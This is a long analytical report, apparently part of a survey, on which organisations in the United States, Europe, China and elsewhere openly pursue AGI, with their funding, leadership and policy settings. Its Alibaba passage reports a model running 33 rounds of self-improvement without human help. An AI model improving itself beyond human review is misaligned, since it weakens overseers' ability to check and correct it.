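Musk, Altman and the other founders set up OpenAI partly because they feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, would control AGI alone. xAI's technical team in 2024 consisted of Musk and 34 others, whose former employers included both DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Google Research and Microsoft Research, according to DW's *AI Lexicon* (2024).

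Several of these organisations grew out of disagreements with OpenAI. The Amodeis left over its direction and its approach to safety. Musk reportedly started xAI because he was unhappy with OpenAI's direction, and Sutskever left in 2024, some months after joining the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman. All of them thought OpenAI was building AGI in the wrong way and decided to build it themselves. These splits increased the number of American labs without many people having to conclude independently that AGI was possible. The nine organisations are therefore much weaker evidence of broad national interest in AGI than nine unconnected ones would be.

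Three people who worked at DeepMind, a European lab based in London, went on to found or lead American organisations on this list. Suleyman and the two founders of Reflection AI needed capital and computing power for large models, and they found both in the United States.

Microsoft's team also drew on a third source, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle that Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reported that Farhadi, who had been the institute's chief executive, moved to Microsoft with Hanna Hajishirzi, who led its open language model, and Ranjay Krishna. All three kept their university posts. They went from open, non-profit research to work on a company's own models, which strengthened an organisation with a stated aim by taking staff from one that was not on the list.

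### Five of nine in the Bay Area

Five of the nine have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, if SpaceXAI is classified by the location of its offices. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco; the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives an address on Market Street. Meta is about 25 miles south in Menlo Park, and Safe Superintelligence is in neighbouring Palo Alto, with a second office in Tel Aviv. The investment group Duke Capital Partners lists offices for SpaceXAI in Palo Alto, Burlingame, New York and London. SpaceXAI's parent, SpaceX, is a Texas corporation registered in Austin, according to its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). If SpaceXAI is classified by its owner instead, the Bay Area total falls to four.

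Seven of the nine American organisations in 2026 have their main offices in two metropolitan areas on the West Coast. Microsoft and Amazon are in the Seattle area, although Amazon placed its AGI SF Lab in San Francisco. Reflection AI is in New York and Keen is in Dallas. In 2020, groups in California led about 40% of the American projects, and universities ran many of the rest. None of the nine in 2026 is a university group.

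## European organisations and where they stand on AGI

Google DeepMind, Europe's best-known lab with a stated aim of building AGI, belongs to an American company. Few independent European companies share that aim. One wants to build superintelligence, but the chief executive of Mistral, the most prominent, has said he does not believe in AGI. In December 2026, seven governments launched a joint research lab in Paris, whose purpose they describe as sovereignty and scientific breakthroughs.

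### Google DeepMind, between London and California

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with AGI as their goal, five years before OpenAI began. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it in 2023 with Google Brain, a research group in California, to form Google DeepMind. AGI remained the goal after both the sale and the merger. In August 2026 Hassabis told staff, "I've been working towards AGI my whole life," and said it now felt close, according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

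The same message announced that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over running the lab day to day and now reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

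In *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) linked the change in Hassabis's role to delayed models and a series of senior departures. Five days later, in a longer account, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) also cited staff exhaustion. Writing for Google, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change more positively in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, pointing to strong demand for the Gemini models and more than 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app.

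The reshuffle makes it harder to assign the lab to a country. The 2020 survey counted DeepMind as British because its leadership was in London. Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab day to day, and when Google made him its chief AI architect in June 2025, Semafor reported that he would move from London to California. If he runs the lab from there, it is no longer clearly British under the survey's rule, even though the headquarters and the chair are still in London.

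A headcount by country would be better evidence than job titles, but Alphabet's annual report does not give one for the lab. The merger with Google Brain made the lab much more American than DeepMind was in 2020. Some people from the Californian side have since left. Jeff Dean, who had been at Google for 27 years, is starting a company called Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Axios reported that Google will invest in the company and supply its cloud computing.

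Google DeepMind still works on AGI in London, so it counts as European activity. It is weaker evidence that Europe can sustain such a lab, because an American company pays for the work and chooses who leads it. In August 2026, that company changed the leadership in a single announcement.

### Independent companies

Five companies based in Europe come up regularly as possible rivals to the American labs. All five have founders who came from American companies or American-owned labs.

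| Company | Base | Funding | Position on AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Paris | €1.7 billion, Series C, September 2025 | Chief executive has rejected the idea |
| AMI Labs | Paris | $1.03 billion, seed round, March 2026 | Founder rejects the term but has sought human-level AI |
| Ineffable Intelligence | London | $1.1 billion, seed round, April 2026 | Wants to build superintelligence |
| Emulate | United Kingdom | Up to $700 million, seed round, in talks in September 2026 | Works on world models, with no AGI aim reported |
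| Aleph Alpha | Heidelberg | More than $500 million, Series B, November 2023 | Turned away from general models in 2024 |

Arthur Mensch, who had worked at DeepMind, founded Mistral in 2023 with two researchers from Meta. In April 2024 he told The New York Times that "the whole A.G.I. rhetoric is about creating God", and added that as an atheist he did not believe in AGI. He was more worried that American companies would shape other countries' cultures through their models.

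Mistral sells language models, a chat assistant and computing services, mainly to companies and governments that want control over where their data goes. It publishes many of its models with open weights, so customers can run them on their own machines. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, Mistral committed in December 2026 to work with Airbus on low-emission aircraft, with BMW and Siemens on models for designing and testing vehicles, and with ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, on developing computing capacity. None of these customers needs AGI, although the French presidency says the computing capacity will power "cutting-edge AI models".

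Mistral does much of the same technical work as OpenAI without sharing its stated aim. The 2020 survey would have left such a company out. Part of the difference between the United States and Europe is in what companies say about similar work.

Yann LeCun also objects to the term AGI, but his goal is closer to AGI than Mensch's is. LeCun, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs. AMI stands for "advanced machine intelligence", which he already preferred to "AGI" while at Meta. He announced that the company would build systems that understand the physical world, keep lasting memories, reason, and plan long sequences of actions. He believes language models cannot achieve this, because text contains too little of what a child or an animal learns by watching and moving. AMI Labs works instead on world models, which learn to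 predict how their surroundings will change.

LeCun's objection to the word "general" led to a public argument with Hassabis in December 2025. LeCun said general intelligence does not exist. In his view, human minds are highly specialised for the physical world and seem general to us only because we cannot imagine the problems we are unable to solve. Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that no finite mind is best at every possible problem, but said a brain can in principle learn almost anything that can be computed, given enough time, memory and data.

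The argument has limited bearing on how to classify AMI Labs, because most of the definitions of AGI in the first section compare a machine with people and do not require it to solve every possible problem. At Meta, LeCun described this line of research as a route to human-level AI, which would meet several of those definitions. AMI Labs is a borderline case, but it would count if organisations were classified by their goal rather than by whether they use the term AGI.

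David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence is the clearest case among the five. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Fortune reported in January 2026 that he wanted to build a superintelligence that never stops learning and discovers the foundations of knowledge for itself. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay he wrote with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, argues that a system that learns by imitating human writing will struggle to go far beyond what people already know, and that one that acts, sees the results and adjusts has no such limit. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned Go only by playing against itself and became stronger than the versions that had studied human games. It is uncertain whether this works outside games, because most real-life situations have no score to learn from.

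Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5.1 billion, a month after AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, according to *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026).

Emulate is a younger company of the same kind. Jack Parker-Holder, Matthew McGill and Philip Ball, all from DeepMind's world-model team, founded it in August 2026. By mid-September they were in advanced funding talks with Index Ventures, Lightspeed and Creandum. The terms were not final. The Financial Times reported a valuation of $3.7 billion before the new money, and Bloomberg reported $3 billion. Parker-Holder had been a main researcher on Genie 3, a DeepMind model that turns a written description into an interactive 3D environment. DeepMind called world models a stepping stone to AGI when it presented Genie 3. But that was DeepMind's aim, and the uses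 Dina lists for world models are training robots and software agents and making games. Emulate does not belong on a list of organisations that state AGI as their aim unless its founders say more.

Aleph Alpha has scaled back its ambitions. Jonas Andrulis, who had worked at Apple, co-founded the company in Heidelberg in 2019, and in its early years it said it was building the technology for an era of "strong AI", an older term for something close to AGI. German newspapers often presented it as the country's answer to OpenAI. In September 2024 Andrulis told Bloomberg that "just having a European LLM is not sufficient as a business model", referring to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The company turned to software that helps businesses and public authorities use AI models, including other developers' models.

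Aleph Alpha gave up on general models because larger companies were improving theirs faster and charging less. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have so far avoided that competition by working on methods that are not central to the large labs' main products. Silver and the founders of Emulate stayed in Britain when they left DeepMind, unlike Suleyman and the founders of Reflection AI.

### The European Future AI Initiative

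Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December 2026. It is planned as a non-profit research lab that will combine public computing power with private money and practise open science, according to the French presidency's communiqué *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026).

All seven founding countries are in the EU. They do not include the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind, Ineffable Intelligence and Emulate are based, or Switzerland, which led two of Europe's three large projects in 2020.

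The communiqué gives three figures, which are easy to mix up:

- **More than €1 billion** to start the initiative. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* also gives this sum.
- **€800 million over five years** from the founding private partners, who include Schwarz Digits and AMD.
- **100 million GPU-hours a year for five years** on public computers. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one of the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

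According to the communiqué, the private money is an "initial seed commitment", while the participating countries are only "planning to support" the lab with computing time. If the €800 million is part of the €1 billion, at least €200 million must come from elsewhere. Spread evenly, the private money comes to €160 million a year.

The lab's partners also limit how independent it can be. Schwarz Digits is the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and the group has also invested in Aleph Alpha. AMD is an American chip designer subject to American export law, so a lab that European leaders call sovereign will depend on AMD from the start.

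EFAI launched at least eight months later than planned. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, described an earlier version called the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission were to launch in the first quarter of 2026 as the best-funded non-profit AI initiative in the world. By the time it launched, five more countries had joined and "Future" had replaced "Frontier" in the name. Telecompaper reports that the lab should begin work in the second quarter of 2027. Its legal body will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which lets several member states run a digital project together, and the Commission has promised to speed up the approvals.

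The change of name fits the research programme. The communiqué describes the programme under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models", so the lab is not meant to be a public version of OpenAI. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* listed four early priorities:

- reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward
- agentic AI, which carries out tasks of many steps
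- physical AI, which controls robots and other machines
- world models

The communiqué lists the lab's aims as keeping talented researchers in Europe, achieving scientific breakthroughs and giving rise to new companies, with no mention of AGI or superintelligence. EFAI should therefore not count as an organisation openly pursuing AGI, though its researchers may work on problems that matter for building it. Its leaders may yet set a different goal. Its advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

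The governments justify the lab by arguing that some research is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power and engineering for a university. But in 2026, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, which both do long-term research with no obvious product, each raised more in one round than EFAI's private partners have pledged for five years. This casts doubt on the claim about venture capital. The two companies also work on two of the lab's four priorities, so EFAI will have to compete with them for staff.

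Openness is a better reason for public funding. Investors who have put a billion dollars into a company will want it to keep valuable results private, whereas a non-profit lab can publish them for every European company and university to use. This only helps if the results are good and European companies use them sooner than American and Chinese ones, which can read the same papers.

EFAI has a clear advantage over the Human Brain Project because it will have more money each year and plans to spend it in a dedicated lab. The Human Brain Project spread its budget over 140 institutions. CFG thinks EFAI's success depends on a clear mission, good security, fast decisions and leaders who understand both technology and politics. Involving seven governments, the Commission and a group of private partners could make fast decisions difficult.

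Germany is also paying for a competition to create AI labs. In July 2026, SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, chose ten teams for a €125 million contest (SPRIND, 2026). Three are from Germany, two each from the United Kingdom, Switzerland and France, and one from Italy. Each can receive up to €26.5 million without giving up shares, though the budget could cover that amount for at most four teams. When SPRIND opened the contest, it described its vision as "three frontier AI labs for Europe".

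SPRIND wants labs that can compete with the United States and China over the coming decade. This goal defines success relative to rivals, as do the EFAI communiqué's references to sovereignty, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic describe a technology they expect to build. A European lab could therefore meet SPRIND's goal without anyone in it believing in AGI.

### The dispute over a European frontier lab

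Max Junestrand runs Legora, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers and one of the largest AI companies in Europe. In September 2026 he told Politico that Europe should put no effort into building a frontier lab and called the idea wishful thinking. *Legora's CEO says a European frontier lab is wishful thinking* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his view that Europe should instead treat models as an input like any other and try to lead the world in what people build with them. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had taken a similar position in her State of the Union address, in which she also supported slowing AI down.

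Junestrand has a stake in whether Europe funds its own lab. Legora runs entirely on models it buys from American labs, and Stanciuc points out that any money Europe does not spend on a lab is available to companies like Legora. But a European lab would also give Legora another supplier, and more suppliers usually mean better terms.

Some academics agree with him in part. In October 2026 the Science Media Center Germany, which collects experts' comments for journalists, asked five researchers about a German government agreement to bring more Nvidia chips to the country. Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) said in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* that Europe's best chance of catching up was in specific applications. But they said the agreement was no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software, a view that is hard to reconcile with buying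 every model from abroad.

The argument from cost is strong if a frontier lab means one that matches OpenAI or Anthropic at what they already do. EFAI's private pledges come to roughly $0.9 billion over five years, and Anthropic may pay SpaceX more than a hundred times as much for computing capacity alone. No lab on EFAI's budget could match them. The argument is weaker against a lab that looks for a different method, because nobody knows what the next method will cost. Small groups have found important methods before. Eight researchers at Google, for example, wrote the 2017 paper behind today's language models. Even so, it took an American company with far more money than EFAI has to turn that discovery into ChatGPT.

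Junestrand's plan also depends on Europeans being able to buy the best models when they need them. In the year before he spoke, European customers repeatedly waited longer than American ones for the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, because American companies and cybersecurity authorities got access first. He told Politico that this was absolutely a competitive disadvantage. In the same interview, he dismissed warnings about AI going rogue as largely marketing that exaggerates what the models can do. The two claims are hard to reconcile, since a short wait for models whose abilities are exaggerated should not hurt a company much.

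A European lab would solve this problem only if its models trailed the frontier by less than the delay, a condition its supporters seldom mention. If customers wait two months for an American model and the European one is a year behind, they will still wait for the American one. A weaker European model would be useful mainly as insurance against a complete loss of access. Von der Leyen seemed to have such a loss in mind in December, when she said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies and that Europe should invest "where the risks of dependency are the greatest".

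CFG argues that a public lab would provide secure access to the technology and control over it, and could also concentrate on making models more reliable. Commercial labs want reliable models too, because their customers do, so the reliability argument assumes that some useful research would not pay for itself soon enough for them to do it.

Others want Europe to spend far more on AI without tying the money to a single lab. In November 2026, 54 entrepreneurs and scientists wrote to EU leaders asking for a radical increase in AI investment in the EU's 2028–2034 budget, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Lista 54”. Czołowi naukowcy i przedsiębiorcy wzywają Brukselę do inwestycji w AI* (2026). The initiative came from Poland. LeCun, who signed the letter, founded a Paris lab and has as direct an interest in the EU's answer as Junestrand does.

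Europe also has to prepare for AGI that somebody else builds. RAND Europe calls for a preparedness plan in its report on Europe and the geopolitics of AGI. Such a plan would be useful whether the first AGI came from California, China or Paris, so governments can adopt it without settling whether Europe should build its own AGI lab, though it would not give them any control over the technology.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) is broader. Its three aims are to build Europe's economic strength and ability to act independently, protect citizens from shocks that AI makes possible, and make public institutions robust. A group of experts wrote it between May and September 2026, without money or direction from any company, government or EU institution. Industry experts could comment on drafts but had no vote or veto, which protects the strategy from the kind of interest that influences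 Junestrand's advice. Not every contributor endorsed the whole text.

Helping businesses adopt AI is central to Junestrand's plan, but the strategy deliberately leaves that subject out, so the two proposals conflict less than they appear to. Europe could encourage companies to build on American models and still prepare its institutions for much more powerful ones. The proposals differ on how far Europe should rely on foreign suppliers. Junestrand accepts that dependence as a necessary drawback, while the strategy treats Europe's ability to act independently as a goal in itself.

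Time may limit the choice more than principle does. At the end of November 2026, an EU envoy warned in a report that Europe had 12 to 18 months to stay in the race with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Raport wysłannika UE* (2026). Nobody can know such a deadline precisely, and such warnings are partly meant to hurry governments. But if it is roughly right, EFAI will have been working for five to fourteen months when the time runs out.

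## China and the rest of the world

China has at least six organisations that say they aim to build AGI or superintelligence. That is fewer than the nine in the United States but more than Europe has, even if Google DeepMind counts as European. The 2020 survey, which searched only in English, found five Chinese projects, none above medium size. Two of today's six, DeepSeek and Z.ai, each reached a valuation of more than $90 billion in 2026.

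| Organisation | City | Who controls it | Main models, late 2026 | Name for the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek V4 | AGI |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou | Public company | Qwen3.8 | AGI, then superintelligence |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing | Private start-up | Kimi K3 | AGI |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Beijing | Public company | GLM-5 series | AGI |
| ByteDance's Seed Edge programme | Beijing (parent) | Part of ByteDance | Doubao and Seed models | General intelligence |
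| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | Beijing | State-backed non-profit | Tong Tong, a simulated child | General AI |

### What the Chinese labs say they are building

DeepSeek's aim is the easiest to document. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the company describes itself as "dedicated to making AGI a reality". In May 2026 Liang told investors that DeepSeek wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and had no interest in anything else, according to a source cited in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Two months later Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) relayed a report that he ranked AGI above making money. Founders rarely tell investors that their returns come second, so these remarks are better evidence than a slogan. But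 investors were competing to get into DeepSeek by then, so Liang risked little by being blunt.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, adopted the aim later. In February 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts that "our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI" (Fortune, 2025). Wu also gave a commercial reason, saying that if anyone achieves AGI, the industry around it will very likely become the largest in the world (Alibaba, 2025).

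That September Wu gave a speech devoted to superintelligence, and Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* reproduces it in translation. He defined AGI as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities that would free people from 80% of routine work, and called it only a beginning. He said AI reaches superintelligence in three stages, first learning from human writing, then acting in the world by using tools, and finally improving itself by learning from raw data that no person has summarised. He placed the AI of 2025 in the second stage. ChinaTalk (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology, called the speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence.

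A year later, Wu's theme was that intelligence was becoming a commodity sold on a large scale, according to *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (北京商报, 2026). He was still pursuing superintelligence. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) reports that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters as a step towards it, and that Wu plans to reach it through recursive self-improvement, in which a model finds its own weaknesses and runs experiments to correct them.

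Alibaba (2026) announced that its Qwen3.8-Max model had completed 33 rounds of improvement on itself without human help in a trial lasting over a month, and that the updated model's score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis had risen from 40 to 45. The company credits part of that gain to ordinary post-training techniques. Even so, a company serious about superintelligence would do this kind of research, which resembles Anthropic's plan to use AI to build better AI.

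Z.ai, still widely known by its earlier name Zhipu, has had this aim longer than the other companies. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in 2019. In a stock exchange filing of March 2026, Knowledge Atlas, as the company is formally called, wrote that "enabling machines to think like humans" had been its sole objective since then. It also gave a formula in which the commercial value of AGI equals the upper bound of intelligence multiplied by the scale of token consumption. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers usually charge by the token. The formula has no threshold at which AGI arrives, so the company can present any better model or increase in token use to shareholders as progress towards it.

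Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023, has discussed AGI mostly in interviews. In a February 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, he described the company as combining OpenAI's technological idealism with ByteDance's approach to business. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon". In 2025, Yang compared AGI to that hidden side and linked exploring it to the company's mission, according to AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*.

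ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the weakest of the company cases because the aim belongs to a research programme, not the whole firm. ByteDance launched the programme, Seed Edge, in January 2025. *Embarking on the Unknown Frontiers of AI* (ByteDance, 2025) said at the launch that the programme aimed at "breakthroughs in general intelligence". One version of the programme's page, *Seed Edge*, calls it "dedicated to establishing general intelligence". Another version, online in November 2026, omits that sentence and lists research topics and working conditions. The topics include memory, online learning and agents, all of which matter for AGI.

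Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020 with government support. He doubts that ever-larger language models will produce general intelligence. In 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a virtual child that gives itself tasks, such as tidying a room, based on values its designers built in.

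MiniMax, a Shanghai company that sells chatbots, video generation and a companion app called Talkie, is arguably a seventh. *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, a study of the two companies' share prospectuses, has a section titled "AGI is what you want it to be". That is a reason for caution in counting companies by their use of the term in documents meant to sell shares.

Most of the nine American organisations had founders or early leaders from OpenAI or DeepMind. The six Chinese organisations have more varied origins: a hedge fund, an online marketplace, a university laboratory, a maker of video apps, a young researcher's start-up and a state-backed institute. This variety suggests that people in China came to the aim by several routes, though the success of ChatGPT probably influenced most of them. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, the year after ChatGPT was released.

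### A hedge fund, platform companies and the stock market

DeepSeek had no outside investors for its first three years. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang had founded earlier and that trades by computer model, paid for the research. Unlike American start-ups without products, DeepSeek did not have to persuade investors that AGI was near. It could also give its models away and charge very little to people who used them through its own service.

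DeepSeek took outside investment in 2026. Jiang reported that it raised about 50 billion yuan in June at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion), and that Liang himself put in about 20 billion. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026) lists the other main investors. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, contributed about 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL contributed about 5 billion. China's national AI investment fund also took part.

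DeepSeek suspended its second funding round in July after posts about Liang's private comments on its reliance on Nvidia chips and on China's AI gap spread online (Stanciuc, 2026, *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*). Investors soon returned, and by October the company had raised its target from 50 billion yuan to about 100 billion (Zhang, 2026, *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL*).

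Company records later put DeepSeek's value at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) and the new investors' stake at 17.3%, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Those figures imply a round of about 106 billion yuan, close to the 105.5 billion in press reports. Together with the first round, outside investors would own roughly a quarter of the company. DeepSeek has no charter or trust like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so its pursuit of AGI depends on Liang's control of the company and his interest in that goal.

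The valuation is hard to justify by current sales. According to Zhang, Liang told investors in September that revenue was running at $1 billion a year, so they valued DeepSeek at about 90 times its annual revenue. They may be betting on AGI, or on the company becoming a standard supplier to Chinese industry, which would be valuable even without AGI.

Like Microsoft and Amazon, Alibaba pays for its research from a large existing business. In 2025 it announced a plan to spend 380 billion yuan on AI infrastructure over three years. Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Alibaba's capital spending was about 67.7 billion yuan ($10 billion), up 75% on a year earlier, while its revenue from AI cloud and computing services was about 48.4 billion yuan. The newspaper also quotes Wang Chao of the think tank Wenyuan, who doubts that one company can coordinate chips,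 data centres and models at once.

ByteDance funds its research programme Seed Edge to give researchers more time, exempting them from half-yearly reviews and giving each project its own computing resources. This addresses a complaint that Chinese AI leaders have made about their own field. At a summit on AGI in January 2026, with speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba, one conclusion was that China lacks tolerance for uncertainty more than it lacks high test scores, according to a summary by the brokerage Longport. Companies under pressure to deliver predictable results tend to improve on known methods. A research programme inside a rich company can avoid that pressure, at least while the parent company is willing to wait for results.

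Zhipu sought a stock market listing much earlier than its American rivals. Qi's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$560 million share sale* reported that the company sought $560 million in Hong Kong at a valuation of $6.6 billion. Trading began on 8 January 2026. TechNode's *Zhipu AI becomes the world's first public company centered on AGI* (2026) reported that Zhipu announced X-Lab the same day, a new unit for research into new model designs and other long-term ideas. According to Jiang's figures, Zhipu's market value had reached $95 billion by mid-June, about fourteen times its first-day value. The company has since proposed a second listing, on the mainland's Sci-Tech Board.

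A stock market listing lets a company raise money from investors who want to bet on AGI instead of asking a parent company. It also makes the company describe what it sells. *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* found that the abbreviation for "model as a service", meaning paid access to Zhipu's models over the internet, appears 96 times in the company's prospectus.

Moonshot has relied on money from private investors, including Alibaba, and increasingly from customers. The research firm Sacra estimates in *Moonshot AI* that Moonshot's annualised revenue rose from $200 million in April 2026 to $1 billion in August, after the launch of Kimi K3.

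Their shareholders make these companies look less independent of each other. China Daily (2026) reports that Alibaba and Tencent both backed Zhipu. Alibaba owns part of Zhipu and Moonshot while competing with both, and Tencent has stakes in DeepSeek and Zhipu. The two companies have thus invested in several attempts at AGI, much as Microsoft, Amazon and Google have done with OpenAI and Anthropic.

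### Does the Chinese state want AGI?

Many analysts of Chinese policy think the government cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching AGI. The main evidence is its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which aims for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan presents AI as a means of modernising factories, hospitals, schools and public services, and sets no date for achieving AGI. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese executives also usually spoke of AI cautiously and as a practical tool before Wu's speech.

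On this view, American labs are racing for AGI while China is trying to make good use of the AI it already has. If that were right, the Chinese organisations on the list would be exceptions that the state tolerates.

A good deal of evidence weighs against such a sharp contrast. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence". The city of Beijing published measures to promote it the following month. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has had state support since 2020. Local government funds invested in Zhipu, and the national AI fund invested in DeepSeek while Liang was saying publicly that AGI was the goal.

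State-owned companies have also invested large sums. China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of DeepSeek's second round, according to Yicai Global. If the round was 105.5 billion yuan, China Mobile's share was about $1.2 billion, more than EFAI's founding private partners have together pledged over five years.

The official statements are ambiguous because the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, such as an ordinary language model. Two English accounts of Zhipu's listing show the difference. TechNode called it the first public company with "AGI foundation models" as its core business. The Beijing government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) used almost the same sentence but wrote "general-purpose artificial intelligence foundation models". The Politburo may therefore have been endorsing general-purpose AI, such as better chatbots, rather than AGI. Wu's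 and Liang's statements are not ambiguous in this way, because both have described what they mean.

State investment is also ambiguous evidence of support for AGI. China Mobile sells cloud services and can profit from a good, cheap Chinese model whether or not it leads to AGI. A local fund may want jobs or a famous company in its city. But the investments show that a company can publicly commit to AGI and still get state money.

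China probably does not have a single position on AGI. In *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start*, zilanqian writes that "China does not have only one brain." The central government has made AI adoption its public priority, while private founders have set AGI as their goal. These goals fit together well as long as the labs' models are useful along the way. They would conflict if chips became so scarce that officials had to choose between running today's models for industry and training the next ones.

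### Six other countries

Outside the United States, China and Europe, governments and companies mostly want AI that works in their own languages and that nobody abroad can switch off. Few of the better-known developers there say they are building AGI.

Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is the most vocal advocate of superintelligence outside the United States and China. He said in 2024 that he was born to bring it about. But SoftBank's largest contribution has been to finance OpenAI, so it does not count here. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, the small Tokyo non-profit that Yamakawa headed, counts because it aims to build AGI modelled on the brain. Sakana AI, also in Tokyo, is much better funded. It studies methods inspired by evolution and adapts AI to Japanese needs.

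Knowing how to build advanced language models does not necessarily lead people to pursue AGI. Canada contributed a great deal to deep learning through the universities of Toronto and Montreal, yet its largest model developer, Cohere, sells AI to businesses and does not claim to be pursuing AGI. Nick Frosst, one of its founders, has said that today's technology is not enough to reach AGI. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, and Sakana's co-founder Llion Jones were among the eight people who wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the Google paper behind today's language models.

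Safe Superintelligence has its second office in Israel, but its lead country is the United States. The best-known Israeli model developer, AI21 Labs, sells to businesses, as Cohere does.

South Korea and India have national programmes to build AI models. In August 2025 the Korean government chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, to compete to build a national model. It asked for at least 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models. In April 2025 India chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a publicly supported model, mainly for the country's many languages.

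The United Arab Emirates has plenty of capital and energy, and its government is eager to use both for AI. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon models, and the company G42 helped develop Jais, a model for Arabic. Neither organisation has made AGI its defining goal. The country is also hosting a large data centre for OpenAI, so it has a part in an American company's pursuit of AGI.

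### What China has that Europe lacks

China has large technology companies, and people often cite Europe's lack of them as a reason for its shortage of AGI labs. Alibaba and ByteDance run their own research, and Alibaba and Tencent also finance start-ups. Europe has no internet platform of comparable size, so a European founder who needs several billion euros has to raise it from venture funds, industrial companies or American investors.

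Industrial companies have invested in AI developers in both China and Europe. The battery maker CATL, the carmaker Geely and the appliance maker Midea all bought into DeepSeek, and the Dutch company ASML led Mistral's 2025 round. But DeepSeek's second round was roughly eight times the size of Mistral's.

China also has a large home market with one main language and one national government, and its stock exchanges have been willing to list AI developers early. It has founders who openly say they want AGI, which is rarer in Europe. Mensch rejected the idea of AGI while Liang and Yang were building companies around it. Funding does not fully explain this difference, because Liang and Mensch both started in 2023 and Liang had no outside investors.

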